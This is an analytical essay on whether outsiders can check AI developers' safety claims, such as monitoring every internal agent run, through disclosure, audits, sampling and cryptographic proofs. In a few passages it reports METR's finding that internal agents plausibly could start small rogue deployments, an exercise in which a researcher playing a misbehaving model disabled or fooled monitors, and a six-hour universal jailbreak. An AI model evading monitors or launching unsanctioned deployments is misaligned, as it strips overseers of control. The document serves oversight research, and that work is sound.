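# Transparency, trust and control: can outsiders check an AI developer without commanding it?

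## What the two assumptions claim

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They train these systems in large data centres, test them, sell access to them and use them in-house for research and programming. The public sees the products and whatever the companies choose to publish about the rest of this work. Governments, researchers and some of the companies have proposed letting outsiders see more of it, through published safety plans, audits, inspections or monitoring devices on the chips that run the systems.

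Two assumptions are common in arguments over such proposals. The first is that seeing into a company is worthless unless the outsider trusts somebody, whether that is the company, the auditor or the maker of the measuring device. The second is that being able to verify what a company does gives an outsider control over it. The first implies that a check does too little and the second that it does too much, but a person can hold both without contradiction.

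### One claim and its doubters

Suppose a developer, the company that builds and runs the AI systems, announces, "Every internal run of our AI agents is monitored." An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, for instance by writing and executing code, and a run is one such task from start to finish. Companies now promise things close to this announcement. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set 1 January 2027 as its target for moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. In that state, the company would keep central records of all its critical AI development work, and AI systems would search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI was also expanding automated monitoring of its models'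 reasoning and tool use, on the grounds that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities.

A developer might not do what it announced, by choice or by mistake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives reasons why a developer might depart from its own safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Following the safety case may be technically hard or expensive, and may rule out lucrative uses that the argument does not cover. Monitoring has the same drawbacks. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, feared that companies would probably break their safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI became very risky within a few years. A mistake could happen if a team started a batch of agents on machines that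 the logging software does not reach, while the company still believed its announcement was true.

A checker is any outside party that tests a developer's claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes several hypothetical doubters: a user who wants to know how private her documents are, a regulator tracing the cause of an accident, an academic without industry's computing power, and a rival developer wondering whether its competitors cut corners. Auditors, specialist evaluators and foreign states can also be checkers.

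These people also want to check different things. A foreign state may care most about how much computing power the developer has and about its training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. A regulator may ask about incidents and safeguards against misuse. The monitoring claim concerns the internal use of models, but it is also relevant to these other concerns, because an incident would first show up in the logs of agent runs.

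### Disclosure, transparency and verification

The announcement is a disclosure, meaning information the developer releases about itself, whether or not anyone can test it. Transparency means that outsiders can learn what the developer is doing, whether through disclosure, access to systems and staff, or both. Verification means establishing whether a specific claim is true using evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word. A company can disclose a great deal without outsiders being able to verify any of it. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published by the developer Anthropic, argues that disclosure lets the public and policymakers distinguish responsible from irresponsible practices, but it can do this only to the extent that the disclosures are true.

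This distinction took shape in AI in the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The project began with trust in AI development generally, but during the writing the group narrowed it to verifiable claims, partly in response to reviewers. They defined these as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. This is looser than formal verification in computer science, which means a mathematical proof that a technical claim holds. They complained that companies had adopted ethics principles that were not binding and that outsiders could not compare with conduct. They pointed out that airline passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety.

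They recommended ten mechanisms, including third-party auditing, audit trails that record how a system was built and used, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. OpenAI, where Brundage then worked, said it would look to adopt several of them.

The group also borrowed a method from safety engineering, in which one breaks a large claim into subclaims and ties each to its evidence by an explicit argument. Applied to the monitoring claim, the method shows how much one short sentence leaves open. "Monitored" might mean that a person reads the logs, that a program scans them, or that they sit unread on a disk. "Every" is worse, since it amounts to saying that no unmonitored run exists anywhere, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, count the lopsided burden of proving negative claims among the main difficulties of the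 field. A checker would need at least three subclaims:

- the developer has a complete list of its agent runs;
- each run on the list sent its full log to the monitor;
- the monitor notices trouble, and somebody acts when it does.

To check that the list is complete, the checker could compare the computing power used by the listed runs with the total that the chips delivered. Any large remainder could include unlisted runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) builds a framework on this pattern. Its subclaims are chosen so that, if all of them hold, they logically imply that nobody used large-scale computing power in breach of the rules.

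In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, a short talk on AI governance, the Oxford researcher Trager (2025) distinguishes two tasks that are both called verification. In the first, the computer scientist's task, the verifier operates the system and checks what it has been doing. In the second, someone else operates the system and tries to signal to the verifier that it has the promised properties. The second task has all the technical problems of the first, but the verifier also has to deal with incomplete information and an operator who may have reasons to mislead.

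Anthropic's own work shows how far apart disclosure and verification can be. *Previous goals*, the company's archive of targets it has met or changed, describes a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs really come from a given set of weights, the numbers the model acquired in training. While building it, the company began to sign all its internal token traffic (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), and the signing caught one rare and harmless glitch. This is verification for Anthropic, but readers of its website get only a disclosure, which is incomplete because the company redacts the public roadmap and keeps the full text for its employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee it.

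Trager also gave a reason for wanting the outside kind, which applies when several competing companies each trade safety against performance. If someone discovers how to make systems safer at every level of performance, a company under pressure can use the gain to improve performance and end up little safer than before. It has less reason to do so if it can be sure that its competitors are holding back too, which requires evidence about systems it does not run.

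### Trust and reliance

Many philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance, such as relying on a chair not to collapse or on the weather not to turn suddenly cold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Annette Baier, whose 1986 work set the terms of the discussion, based the distinction on the other party's reasons. To trust someone, in her view, is to count on them to do the right thing, and not merely out of fear or by accident. In her Tanner Lectures she tied trust to our beliefs about the good or ill will of others towards us. Trusting can therefore be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", as she put it in a remark quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while reliance on a chair can only be disappointed.

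Trusting someone also means leaving them some discretion. Watching and constraining a person can reduce the risk of being let down, but past some point more watching means less trust. A developer that says "trust us, we monitor everything" is asking for that discretion, and a checker who reads the logs no longer grants it, at least regarding the logs.

It is less clear whether one can trust a company in Baier's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement that we can sensibly talk of trusting institutions only if such trust resembles trust between people in important respects. A simpler definition is enough for checking developers: to trust a party is to rely on its honesty or competence without being able to check it on the point at issue. This definition keeps the vulnerability and discretion in Baier's account but drops the good will, since a regulator need not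 assume that a company wishes it well. Residual trust is the trust a checker still needs after making a check.

The thinner notion keeps one consequence of Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. An auditor who runs a mathematical proof and keeps quiet about a fault betrays the checker who uses it. The checker only relies on the mathematics itself, so its failure would not be a betrayal.

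### Strong and weak forms

Each assumption has a strong form, about what must always be true, and a weak form, about what usually happens. People rarely say which one they mean.

| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Trust assumption | Outsiders can never learn what a developer is doing without trusting somebody. | With the tools and institutions that exist, outsiders usually have to trust somebody on a point that matters. |
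| Control assumption | Anyone able to verify a developer's conduct necessarily controls it. | Those who gain the ability to verify usually gain enough power to settle what the developer does. |

One clear counterexample refutes a strong form of either assumption but is almost no evidence against a weak form. Testing a weak form requires evidence about how often things go one way or the other.

Satellite photographs show that verification does not necessarily bring control. Harack and colleagues note that they let one state scrutinise another without the other's cooperation. A government can use them to confirm that a rival's data centre is the declared size without gaining command of it. But the typical checker of an AI company needs the company's cooperation, because outsiders cannot see in detail what its chips compute. That checker may be a regulator with the power to fine the company,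 or a customer who can leave. The weak form is about checkers like these, so the satellite example is not evidence for or against it.

Whether the trust assumption holds depends largely on who "somebody" is. If it means the developer, the photographs again refute the strong form, but if it means anybody at all, the strong form is very hard to refute. Even zero-knowledge auditing, which uses cryptography to let a developer prove a statement about its software without revealing the software, still requires trust, according to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025). Instead of trusting the developer to be honest, outsiders must trust that the cryptography is sound and that the proof is about the real software.

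People who want checks without trust mostly ask for less than the phrase suggests. The forum post *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* urges people to respond to a request for trust by demanding a proof with a specific scope, but grants that existing proofs suit only some cases, such as small amounts of confidential data already known to be authentic. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a July 2026 supplement to a scenario about the next decade and a half, calls for "trustless verification" between the United States and China, in which neither government has to believe the other. One variant in the plan still involves "handing off trust" to auditors who live inside sealed data centres.

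People who claim that transparency is worthless without trust also need to show that reducing the trust required has no value, a step they tend to skip. Even if the strong form is true and some trust always remains, an outsider who once had to take the company's word on everything might now have to trust only one auditor on one narrow question. That is a large gain, but whether it is large enough depends on the auditor and the stakes.

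The weak form of the control assumption matters to a company deciding whether to let an evaluator in, because the company's risk depends on what usually happens. The strong form matters to whoever designs the check, because if it is false, an arrangement without the feared result is possible and worth looking for.

### Four steps of power

Authority is a recognised right to decide what the developer does. Influence is any effect on the developer's decisions, with or without such a right. Control is the ability to settle what the developer does, through authority or through influence strong enough to have the same effect. Brundage and colleagues defined transparency and discussed trust at length in their list of key terms but had no entry for authority or control. They warned that verification alone would not make development responsible, and that governments and standards bodies would have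 to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

A checker's power is easier to see in steps. Suppose the checker discovers that one research team's agents ran unmonitored for a month.

1. **Knowing.** The checker learns of the gap and may raise it with the developer, which can close the gap or leave it open.
2. **Publishing.** The checker tells others. Customers, journalists, legislators and rivals now know that the announcement was false.
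3. **Attaching consequences.** Somebody makes the developer pay for the gap, or rewards it for closing it. A customer cancels a contract, an insurer raises a premium, a regulator imposes a fine.
4. **Ordering or forbidding.** Somebody with a recognised right to do so tells the developer to stop the team's agents until the monitoring covers them.

One party need not take all four steps. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access to non-public systems and staff, may know a good deal but be free to publish little of it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, verification follows the developer's or state's declarations and can lead to enforcement. The verifier may be a government body or a third party, so whoever finds a breach need not be the one who punishes it. In arms control, as Brundage and colleagues point out, no outside power can force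 states to comply. A state that detects cheating has to respond by its own means, such as sanctions or building the same weapon, and the consequences can be severe even though nobody can give orders.

Whether a checker controls a developer depends on the consequences the developer would face, not on whether the checker can give orders. An order gives no control if the developer can ignore it without serious consequences, and serious consequences can give control without any order. A fine worth an hour's revenue is a nuisance, whereas losing the supply of chips would end the business. Publishing a finding can be enough if customers would leave at once. Even knowing about a problem can be enough if the checker privately threatens to publish unless the developer fixes it, although the force of that threat comes from what others would do with the news.

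A workable test is whether the developer could refuse to change anything in response to a finding and withstand the consequences. If so, the checker has influence; otherwise it has control, whatever its formal rights. Some cases remain unclear because companies and their critics disagree about which consequences a company can withstand, but the alternatives are worse. If every effect counted as control, any newspaper with a critical story would control the company it wrote about, and the control assumption would be trivially true. If only formal command counted, the assumption would not cover an evaluator whose bad report no developer could survive.

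The test also has to be applied to a specific decision. A checker who can force the developer to monitor one team's agents controls that decision, but can't necessarily choose which models the developer trains, whom it hires or when it releases a product. Anyone who says that verification gives the checker control over the developer as a whole has to show how control over one decision leads to control over the others.

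## When a developer's own disclosures can be believed

Outsiders usually start with what the developer publishes. When a company releases a model, it often also publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran on the model and the safeguards it added. Some companies also write risk reports, in which they use the results of such tests to argue how much danger their systems pose. Readers have to decide how much of these disclosures to believe.

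### What the reader takes on faith

Suppose the developer that claims to monitor every agent run backs this up by reporting that staff planted 100 violations and the monitor caught 95. Readers have to assume that staff really ran this test and counted correctly, and that the developer didn't leave out a second trial in which the monitor caught only 60. Even then, the figure overstates how well the monitor works if staff picked violations that were easy to spot.

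Even an honest and full disclosure can fail to show whether a model is dangerous. Transformer quoted an independent analyst who had studied OpenAI's published tests of whether its model o1-preview could help someone make biological weapons. The tests used multiple-choice questions as a substitute for the real task. The analyst could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

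Evaluators with inside access see more than the public does. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, answered METR's questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to mark where its conclusions drew on this non-public evidence. Readers can see from these marks that more evidence exists, but they have no way to weigh it.

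### O'Neill's case against more openness

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that publishing more information does not necessarily give people better reasons to trust. She thought that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Families and doctors, for example, keep many secrets without deceiving anyone. Openness removes secrecy, but it does not stop people from publishing lies.

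She thought that openness could even make matters worse. Readers receive large amounts of unsorted information and misinformation that they cannot assess, and people who know that everything they write will become public start to soften it, like employers who write bland references. She concluded that openness is unlikely to raise trust unless people already trust whoever sorts and assesses the information. This conclusion is close to the trust assumption. Her argument also fits AI companies fairly well, since a developer that expects journalists and opposing lawyers to read its risk report has a reason not to write down its more awkward doubts.

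One part of her case is weak. She observed that public distrust seemed to have grown in the same years as openness. But in the same lectures she argued that opinion polls are poor evidence of distrust, because people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. By that argument, the polls can't show that openness failed to raise trust. Her points about flooding and massaging do not depend on the polls.

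In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen accepts O'Neill's argument and adds another harm. O'Neill feared that experts would invent reasons for the public while acting as before. Nguyen thinks public scrutiny can also change what experts do, by pushing them towards actions they can justify to people without their expertise. His example is Charity Navigator, a watchdog that for years rated charities largely on how little they spent on overheads. Charities competed for ratings by cutting staff and administration so much that their work suffered. If the public judged a developer by the share of agent runs it logs, the developer might log everything and read very little of it.

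Nguyen still wants transparency where there is good reason for distrust. He thinks scrutiny is most justified when the people under it are likely to be corrupt or biased and the people doing it are careful and well-intentioned. He also considers it more intrusive to open a process to the general public than to other experts. AI developers have large commercial interests in looking safe, so they are reasonable candidates for scrutiny, and a technical evaluator can follow reasons that most readers of a system card would not understand. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to crude public scores than to giving evaluators detailed access.

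Others have narrowed the objection in similar ways. *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* points out that a danger of one form of transparency need not be a danger of every form. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) criticises the habit, common during the COVID-19 pandemic, of asking whether governments were releasing enough information. It argues that trust in a crisis often suffers because the public has no part in the reasoning behind a decision. For a developer, this would mean explaining why it tolerates an unmonitored group of machines, which may help outsiders more than another thousand pages of logs. But a company can invent an explanation too, so outsiders would still want to check it.

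O'Neill herself argued that people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a particular source and run some checks on that source's honesty and reliability. She did not think checking would remove the need for trust, since someone can always ask whether the auditors are trustworthy. Her argument shows that uncheckable disclosures are of little use, however many a company publishes, but a specific, checkable disclosure may still be useful to a reader who distrusts the company.

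### How silence can give a developer away

Two economic models from 1981 explain how disclosure could inform people who don't assume the company has good will. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a single seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way and so prints the true number.

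Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misreport them. If buyers can detect that he is withholding something, they assume the worst, so he does best to disclose everything.

The same reasoning works for a group of developers whose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Customers, insurers and regulators treat any silent developer as if it had the average score of the silent group. If every developer is silent, that average is 50, so those above 50 gain by proving their scores. The silent group then runs from 0 to 50 and averages 25, which gives those above 25 a reason to disclose. The average falls again, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing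 to gain by disclosing.

Now suppose that disclosure takes staff time or reveals secrets that rivals can use, and that this harms a developer as much as losing 20 points would. A developer will disclose only if its score minus 20 is higher than the silent group's average. At first that average is 50, so only developers scoring above 70 disclose. The silent group then averages 35, so those above 55 disclose too, and so on.

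| Round of reasoning | Average of the silent group, free disclosure | Average of the silent group, disclosure costing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 35 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 23.75 |
| End point | 0 | 20 |

When disclosure costs 20, the process stops at a score of 40. A developer with exactly 40 ends up with 20 whether it discloses (40 minus 20) or stays silent (the average score of the silent group), and everyone below 40 stays silent. Outsiders learn that a silent developer scores below 40, but they can't distinguish a 35 from a 5. When scores are spread evenly, the cut-off is twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 no developer gains by disclosing.

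These outsiders all rely on the proof being sound and on the developer pursuing its own interest, rather than on the developer's good will. If the "somebody" in the trust assumption is the developer, the assumption is false in these models.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. If the salesman has ten test results and the buyer can take in three, the salesman reports the best three. A sceptical buyer can correct for this by assuming that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three, but only if the buyer knows there were ten. A reader who doesn't know how many tests a developer ran before writing its system card can't make this correction.

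### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

Unravelling requires that outsiders can check the claims, that a developer loses more by lying than it gains, and that outsiders know the developer has the evidence. The burden of disclosure must also be small compared with what the developer loses by staying silent. AI developers meet these conditions only in part.

Outsiders can easily check only some of a developer's claims. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which any third party can measure, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A developer's claim that its safeguards are strong is hard to check in the same way as the doctor's, until somebody tries to break the safeguards the company actually uses.

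An outside check may not fully cover the version of a model that a developer releases, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, rated GPT-5.5 the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI offered a version to the general public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around those safeguards. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its external red-teaming campaigns, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses, had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. But AISI could not properly test the launch version.

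Transformer concluded, roughly correctly, that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Outsiders took part in the later tests, but the public learned the results from OpenAI. The safeguards may well have been robust, as Transformer acknowledged, and OpenAI could also monitor requests and ban accounts. But OpenAI's reassurance was about a different version from the one AISI had independently assessed. A sceptic in Milgrom's model would treat the missing test as bad news, but that inference is sound only if OpenAI could have arranged the test and chose not to.

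Grossman suggested that when buyers can't check quality directly, the seller should guarantee something buyers can observe. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but notices when it breaks down, so a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns invites suspicion. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for harm its models cause. This would work for harms that a court can trace to a model and that the company can afford to pay for. It would work much less well for catastrophes, which are a main subject of the risk reports.

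The models also assume that sellers do not lie. Grossman relied on guarantees to justify this, and Milgrom on product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws. An AI company's customers cannot count its monitored agent runs themselves. A false claim about those runs would come out only through a leak, an incident or an investigation, although new statutory reporting duties may make lying riskier.

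Vague promises make it even harder to show that a company has broken its word. Google promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public models. Transformer reported that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Some people argued that the commitments did not require a report on the day of release. A company that publishes late has not lied, but outsiders have little to enforce if its promise set no deadline.

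The Gemini delay also shows why it matters whether outsiders know that evidence exists. For weeks they could not tell whether Google had bad results, good results not yet written up, or no results. Such doubt can stop unravelling even when disclosure is free. Suppose half the developers have tested their systems, and outsiders cannot tell which half. The untested developers have nothing to disclose, so they stay silent. Their true scores average 50, which raises the silent group's average and lets tested developers with poor scores hide among them. The process now stops at about 41 instead of zero, and every tested developer below that score keeps quiet. A developer that expects a poor result also has a reason not to run the test.

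The hardest condition for outsiders to judge is how much a developer loses by disclosing information. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives developers a point for each item of information they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the center's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI one point on the first 29 items, which cover training data and computing resources. OpenAI earned the point by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. It had not disclosed how much data or computing power it used, although the index requires these amounts to only one significant figure. It had given a general description of its data sources, but the scorers found it too unclear to earn a point.

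A reader who followed Milgrom strictly and assumed the worst about all 28 missing items would be mistaken wherever OpenAI had another reason for silence. Disclosing the amount of computing power might help rivals, and listing data sources might help people who want to sue. It's harder to see what secret the company would lose by disclosing the pay of the workers who label its data, which is also missing. Perhaps the answer is embarrassing, or perhaps few customers care, in which case silence doesn't hurt OpenAI and it is under no pressure to disclose. The index can't show which explanation is right, and isn't meant to. Developers score points for disclosing information, so a high score would be evidence of openness, not accuracy.

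### METR's report and the option to leave unannounced

An outside assessor can check some of what readers cannot. METR attempted this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once, and published the results in May 2026 as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

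Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was advancing. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them.

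A developer could truthfully announce that it monitors every run and still have monitors that a capable agent might one day switch off. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

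The companies had some say over what the public learned. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report, and the companies had no right to approve it. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. They could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR explicitly noted a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. Readers can't check METR's statement that, apart from any exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions.

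Assessors, too, choose what to disclose with their audience in mind. METR openly acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected its choices. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. In the *Progress Report*, which it addressed to its supporters, METR called the project the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date and did not mention this restraint.

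The exit option is the term that matters most to anyone who wants to draw conclusions from silence. Any company could leave the project without an announcement, for any reason, at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. Suppose a fifth company had joined, read a damning private report and left. The public report would look the same as if METR had never invited that company. Outsiders therefore can't treat a developer's absence as a sign of bad results, and a company with bad results can hide among companies that never took part, just as a tested developer can hide among untested ones.

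The four named companies stayed, and they approved evidence for a conclusion unflattering to the industry. This makes the report more credible, because companies able to suppress everything unwelcome would probably have blocked that conclusion. It is weaker evidence about any one company, since METR avoided comparisons and no company had to answer for the finding alone.

METR had no power to make anyone take part, and without the exit option it might have had fewer participants and learned less. It described the pilot as "not designed to provide robust accountability", tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and called for clearer standards on what the assessor and the public should learn. METR could easily publish the list of invited companies in advance. The public could then see which companies refused or left, and a company that left would have to explain itself or let outsiders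 assume the worst. That prospect might lead some companies to refuse at the outset, but the public would know which ones.

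## How a claim can be checked without believing the developer

A checker who doubts the developer needs evidence that would be different if the claim were false. Cryptography and chip design offer several ways to produce it. The claim that every internal agent run is monitored is a good test of these methods. Suppose the developer made a million runs last month and keeps a log of each, with the monitor's verdict at the end.

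### Fixing the logs in advance

The developer might rewrite a log after someone asks to see it. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. The developer runs each log through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. Changing one comma in the log produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second log with the same fingerprint as the first.

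The developer can give the checker one fingerprint instead of a million. It pairs off the logs' fingerprints and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one is left, which takes 20 rounds for a million logs. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. If the checker later asks for log 412,006, the developer supplies that log and 20 other fingerprints from the tree. The checker can then repeat the 20 steps, without seeing any other log, to check whether they produce the fingerprint it already holds.

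The developer computes a single line of text from a month of logs. The checker can use that line to confirm that any log it reads later is the same log the developer held on the day it committed. The developer has to commit before it learns which logs the checker wants, or it could alter only those.

Commitments take very little computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that it took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the complete record of intermediate calculations from a run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters (weights).

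### How many logs to open

A checker cannot read a million logs, so they open some at random. If a share f of the runs is faulty, a randomly chosen run is fault-free with probability 1 − f, and k independently chosen runs are all fault-free with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one faulty run is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of runs are unmonitored, a checker who samples 300 runs at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them. If 0.1% are unmonitored, the chance falls to about a quarter, and the checker needs about 3,000 samples to reach 95%. As a rule of thumb, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the unmonitored share.

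| Share of runs that are faulty | Chance that 300 samples catch one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

A sample of 300 logs is about as informative for a billion runs as for a million, so sampling suits very large developers. But it is a poor way to find rare, serious faults. If only one of a million runs was both unmonitored and dangerous, a sample of 300 would have a 0.03% chance of including it, and the checker would have to open 950,000 logs for a 95% chance.

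The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every fault they examine. If they recognise only half, the effect is the same as halving f, and the 95% in the example falls to 78%.

A worse problem for this claim is that an unmonitored run may have no log. If the developer left the run off the list, the checker can't find it by sampling the list. The checker has to sample something the developer can't edit, such as machine time. It could pick 300 random combinations of a chip and a minute, and ask what the chip was doing in that minute. If unlisted runs used 1% of the machine time, the checker would have a 95% chance of picking at least one minute from such a run. To hide the run, the developer would then have to pass that minute off as idle time or as part of another run.

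A checker can expose a falsified log by using an independent measurement, such as a power reading, or by recomputing the output. To recompute it, the checker feeds the logged input to the same model and compares the result with the logged output. A mismatch suggests that the developer altered the log or used a different model.

Mismatches can also occur when the developer is honest. AI chips can get slightly different results from adding the same numbers in a different order, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May. A tiny difference can change the choice of one token, and then every later token may change too. *DiFR* (2025) addresses this problem, as does TOPLOC, a method that compares features of the model's intermediate calculations and accepts a match that is close enough, according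 to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Any such tolerance might leave room for small cheats, such as running a slightly more compressed version of the model.

Recomputing 300 runs out of a million adds about 0.03% to the total computation if the runs are of similar size. Getting access is harder, because the checker needs the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests re-running samples in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak, and calls this "a tall order".

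Another variant needs less computation because it avoids the full re-run. The developer commits to all the intermediate numbers of a calculation, and the checker asks to see a few random paths through them, from the output back to the input. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that in a test on Llama-2-7B, the evidence was about 3.4 megabytes and took 12 milliseconds to check. Producing a full cryptographic proof for the same model with an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds. But a few paths cover only a small part of the calculation, so the checker has to repeat the procedure many times to gain confidence, and each repetition reveals the weights along the paths.

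### Proving a statement about secret logs

Logs of internal research contain trade secrets, and a developer may refuse to open even 300 of them. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove a statement about the logs while keeping them secret. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a toy example, in which a program adds two secret numbers. The proof lets anyone verify that the program ran properly and returned 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

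For the monitoring claim, the secret input would be the logs. The public inputs would be the logs' fingerprint and a short program that looks for a verdict at the end of each log. The output would be a proof that this program, run on the logs with that fingerprint, found a verdict in every one. Because the program reads all million logs, the checker doesn't risk missing a rare gap, as it would with sampling.

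Proving that the promised monitor produced those verdicts is much harder. The monitor is often an AI model itself, and a developer could save money by quietly using a smaller one. To rule this out, the developer has to prove the monitor's whole calculation, which involves billions of multiplications for each token. Until recently this was too slow to be practical. *DiFR* cites an estimate, extrapolated from zkLLM's published speed for a model of 13 billion parameters, that the proofs for 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

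Proving which model produced a reply has since become much faster. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that does this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handles about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open 400-billion-parameter model, on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

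The company running the model first commits to its weights, which takes about 39 minutes and lasts for about 16 million requests. It then attaches a proof of about 19 megabytes to each request. A customer can check the proof in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights. Making a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the same text normally.

Those are Anthropic's own measurements, and they apply to a narrow task. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, while an agent's log can run to many thousands. It also covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas companies normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds as it goes. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number version's top choice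 at every token. So a developer would have to run its monitor in whole numbers or accept a test that tolerates some deviation. Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services.

The proofs also depend on software that somebody has to check. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound. Help Net Security points out that they don't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs all agree. A person would have to compare them by hand.

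Solberg describes a rival system, Sable, which covers more of each reply. It proves every generated token, the random choices among possible tokens and the point where the reply stops, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, a 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents. If the monitor were a model of that size and each log had 4,096 tokens, proofs for a million runs would cost about $64,000 and proofs for 300 sampled runs less than $20, which a developer should be able to afford.

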